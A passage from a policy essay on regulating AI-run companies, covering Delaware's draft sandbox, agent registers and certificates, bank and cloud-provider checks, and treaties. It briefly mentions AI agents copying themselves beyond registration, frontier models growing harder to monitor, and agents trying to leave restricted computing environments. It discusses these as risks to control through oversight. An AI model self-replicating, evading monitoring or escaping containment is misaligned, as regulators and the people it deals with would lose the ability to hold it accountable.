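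Delaware would collect the fees, while much of the harm would fall on people who can't vote there. Supporters of AICs expect the new form to catch on. In a Fortune commentary (2026), they say that the series LLC, which keeps several separate pools of assets inside one company, and the public benefit corporation were each contested at first and then "widely adopted". If AICs followed the same path, states would have to compete for them, and lighter supervision would be one of the easiest things to offer.

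Delaware also has a reputation to protect, since a large fraud by an AIC could scare away some of the ordinary companies that pay most of the $2 billion. A small jurisdiction with few companies would have less to lose. Delaware is therefore a less worrying place to start than many others, but that helps little if the next jurisdiction copies the liability shield and leaves out the capital rules.

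Delaware's draft would also let the Sandbox Committee make agreements with regulators elsewhere. These could allow Delaware's participants to operate in other jurisdictions and let Delaware accept businesses that another regulator had approved. They could spread good standards, but they could also let a company enter Delaware by getting approval from the most lenient regulator. The committee should accept another regulator's decision only if that regulator's tests are at least as strict as its own.

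### Registers and identifiers

Officials would not need to find an agent's software if everyone it dealt with could check whether it was still authorised. The draft would give Ostler's owner a registration number to show customers. But the number belongs to the business, so the owner could replace the agent and keep the same number.

The digital certificate in the A-corp proposal would go further. The agent in charge would hold a master key and could give other agents narrow permissions, such as spending up to $100. Investigators could trace each action back through these permissions to the company and its human owners. If officials could also revoke the certificate, a travel agency in Utah or Germany would know to stop paying Ostler, wherever it was running.

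Blycha and colleagues explain that current systems can confirm that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose that organisations admit only registered agents, and they warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to economic instability.

A valid certificate would show who was responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent was behaving well. Evaluations in 2026 found that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, so regulators could not assume they would quickly discover a registered agent's misconduct. Anyone who stole Ostler's master key could also act in its name until somebody noticed. The register would need a fast way to report a stolen key and a rule on who bears the loss in the meantime.

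### Banks and computing providers

Registration has little force unless an unregistered agent loses access to something it needs. Banks are an obvious place to start because they already have to identify their customers. They could refuse to let an agent operate an account unless the company had a valid registration and a named human controller. *How to Count AIs* suggests using access to American markets and computing power in a similar way to reach companies that move to the least regulated jurisdiction.

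Computing providers know less about their customers than banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers. A rule for AI agents would also have to specify which account a provider must close and how quickly. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to a restricted environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. A provider that uses tools like this could carry out a suspension order more easily.

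These checks would also give private firms great power over lawful businesses. A bank that feared a fine might close the accounts of every company that used an AI agent, and a hosting firm might act on a forged order. Providers should have to verify an order with the regulator, keep a copy of the suspended system, and restore the account promptly if a court finds a mistake. The rules would still not reach models run on private hardware or providers in countries that do not cooperate.

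### Refusing recognition

A country that refuses to recognise an AI-run company could leave the company's victims with nobody to sue. It would do better to withhold the advantages of personhood but keep the liabilities. German law offers a precedent. After Britain left the EU, a Munich court ruled in 2021 that a British limited company run from Germany no longer had legal capacity there in that form. German law would instead treat such a business as a partnership or a sole trader, which can make the owners personally liable. Germany could treat an AI-run company the same way if it was run from Germany and no treaty protected it.

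An American state could try a narrower version:

> A company managed by an AI agent may not rely on limited liability in this state unless it has registered the agent and named a human who can stop it. Anyone the company harms in this state may sue it, whether or not it has registered the agent.

The rule covers any company that an AI agent manages, because limiting it to AICs would leave out ordinary LLCs. It would have to apply equally to local and foreign companies. Even so, an owner would argue that the law of the company's home state decides whether owners are liable, and the courts might agree.

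### Treaties

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the treaty. The United States signed it that year, but signing does not bind a country to a treaty's rules until it ratifies. The convention requires its members to ensure accountability for harm to human rights from AI systems and to cooperate with one another, but lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. It does not settle whether an AI system can be a legal person, or whether one country must recognise an AI person created in another.

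A treaty that helped with Ostler would have to be more specific. It would let Delaware send a suspension order to an Irish authority, which could have the hosting firm stop the agent and preserve its logs within hours. It would also set minimum standards for registers and let members refuse companies from places that didn't meet them. Governments would take years to negotiate this, and countries that earned more from lenient registration would have less reason to join.

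Banking regulators can put pressure on lenient countries without every country's consent. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then examine customers from those countries more closely, which gives the countries a reason to tighten their controls. Governments could similarly list jurisdictions that register AI-run companies without identifying who controls them. A small country might still decide that the registration fees were worth it, but its companies would find it harder to open bank accounts where their customers live.
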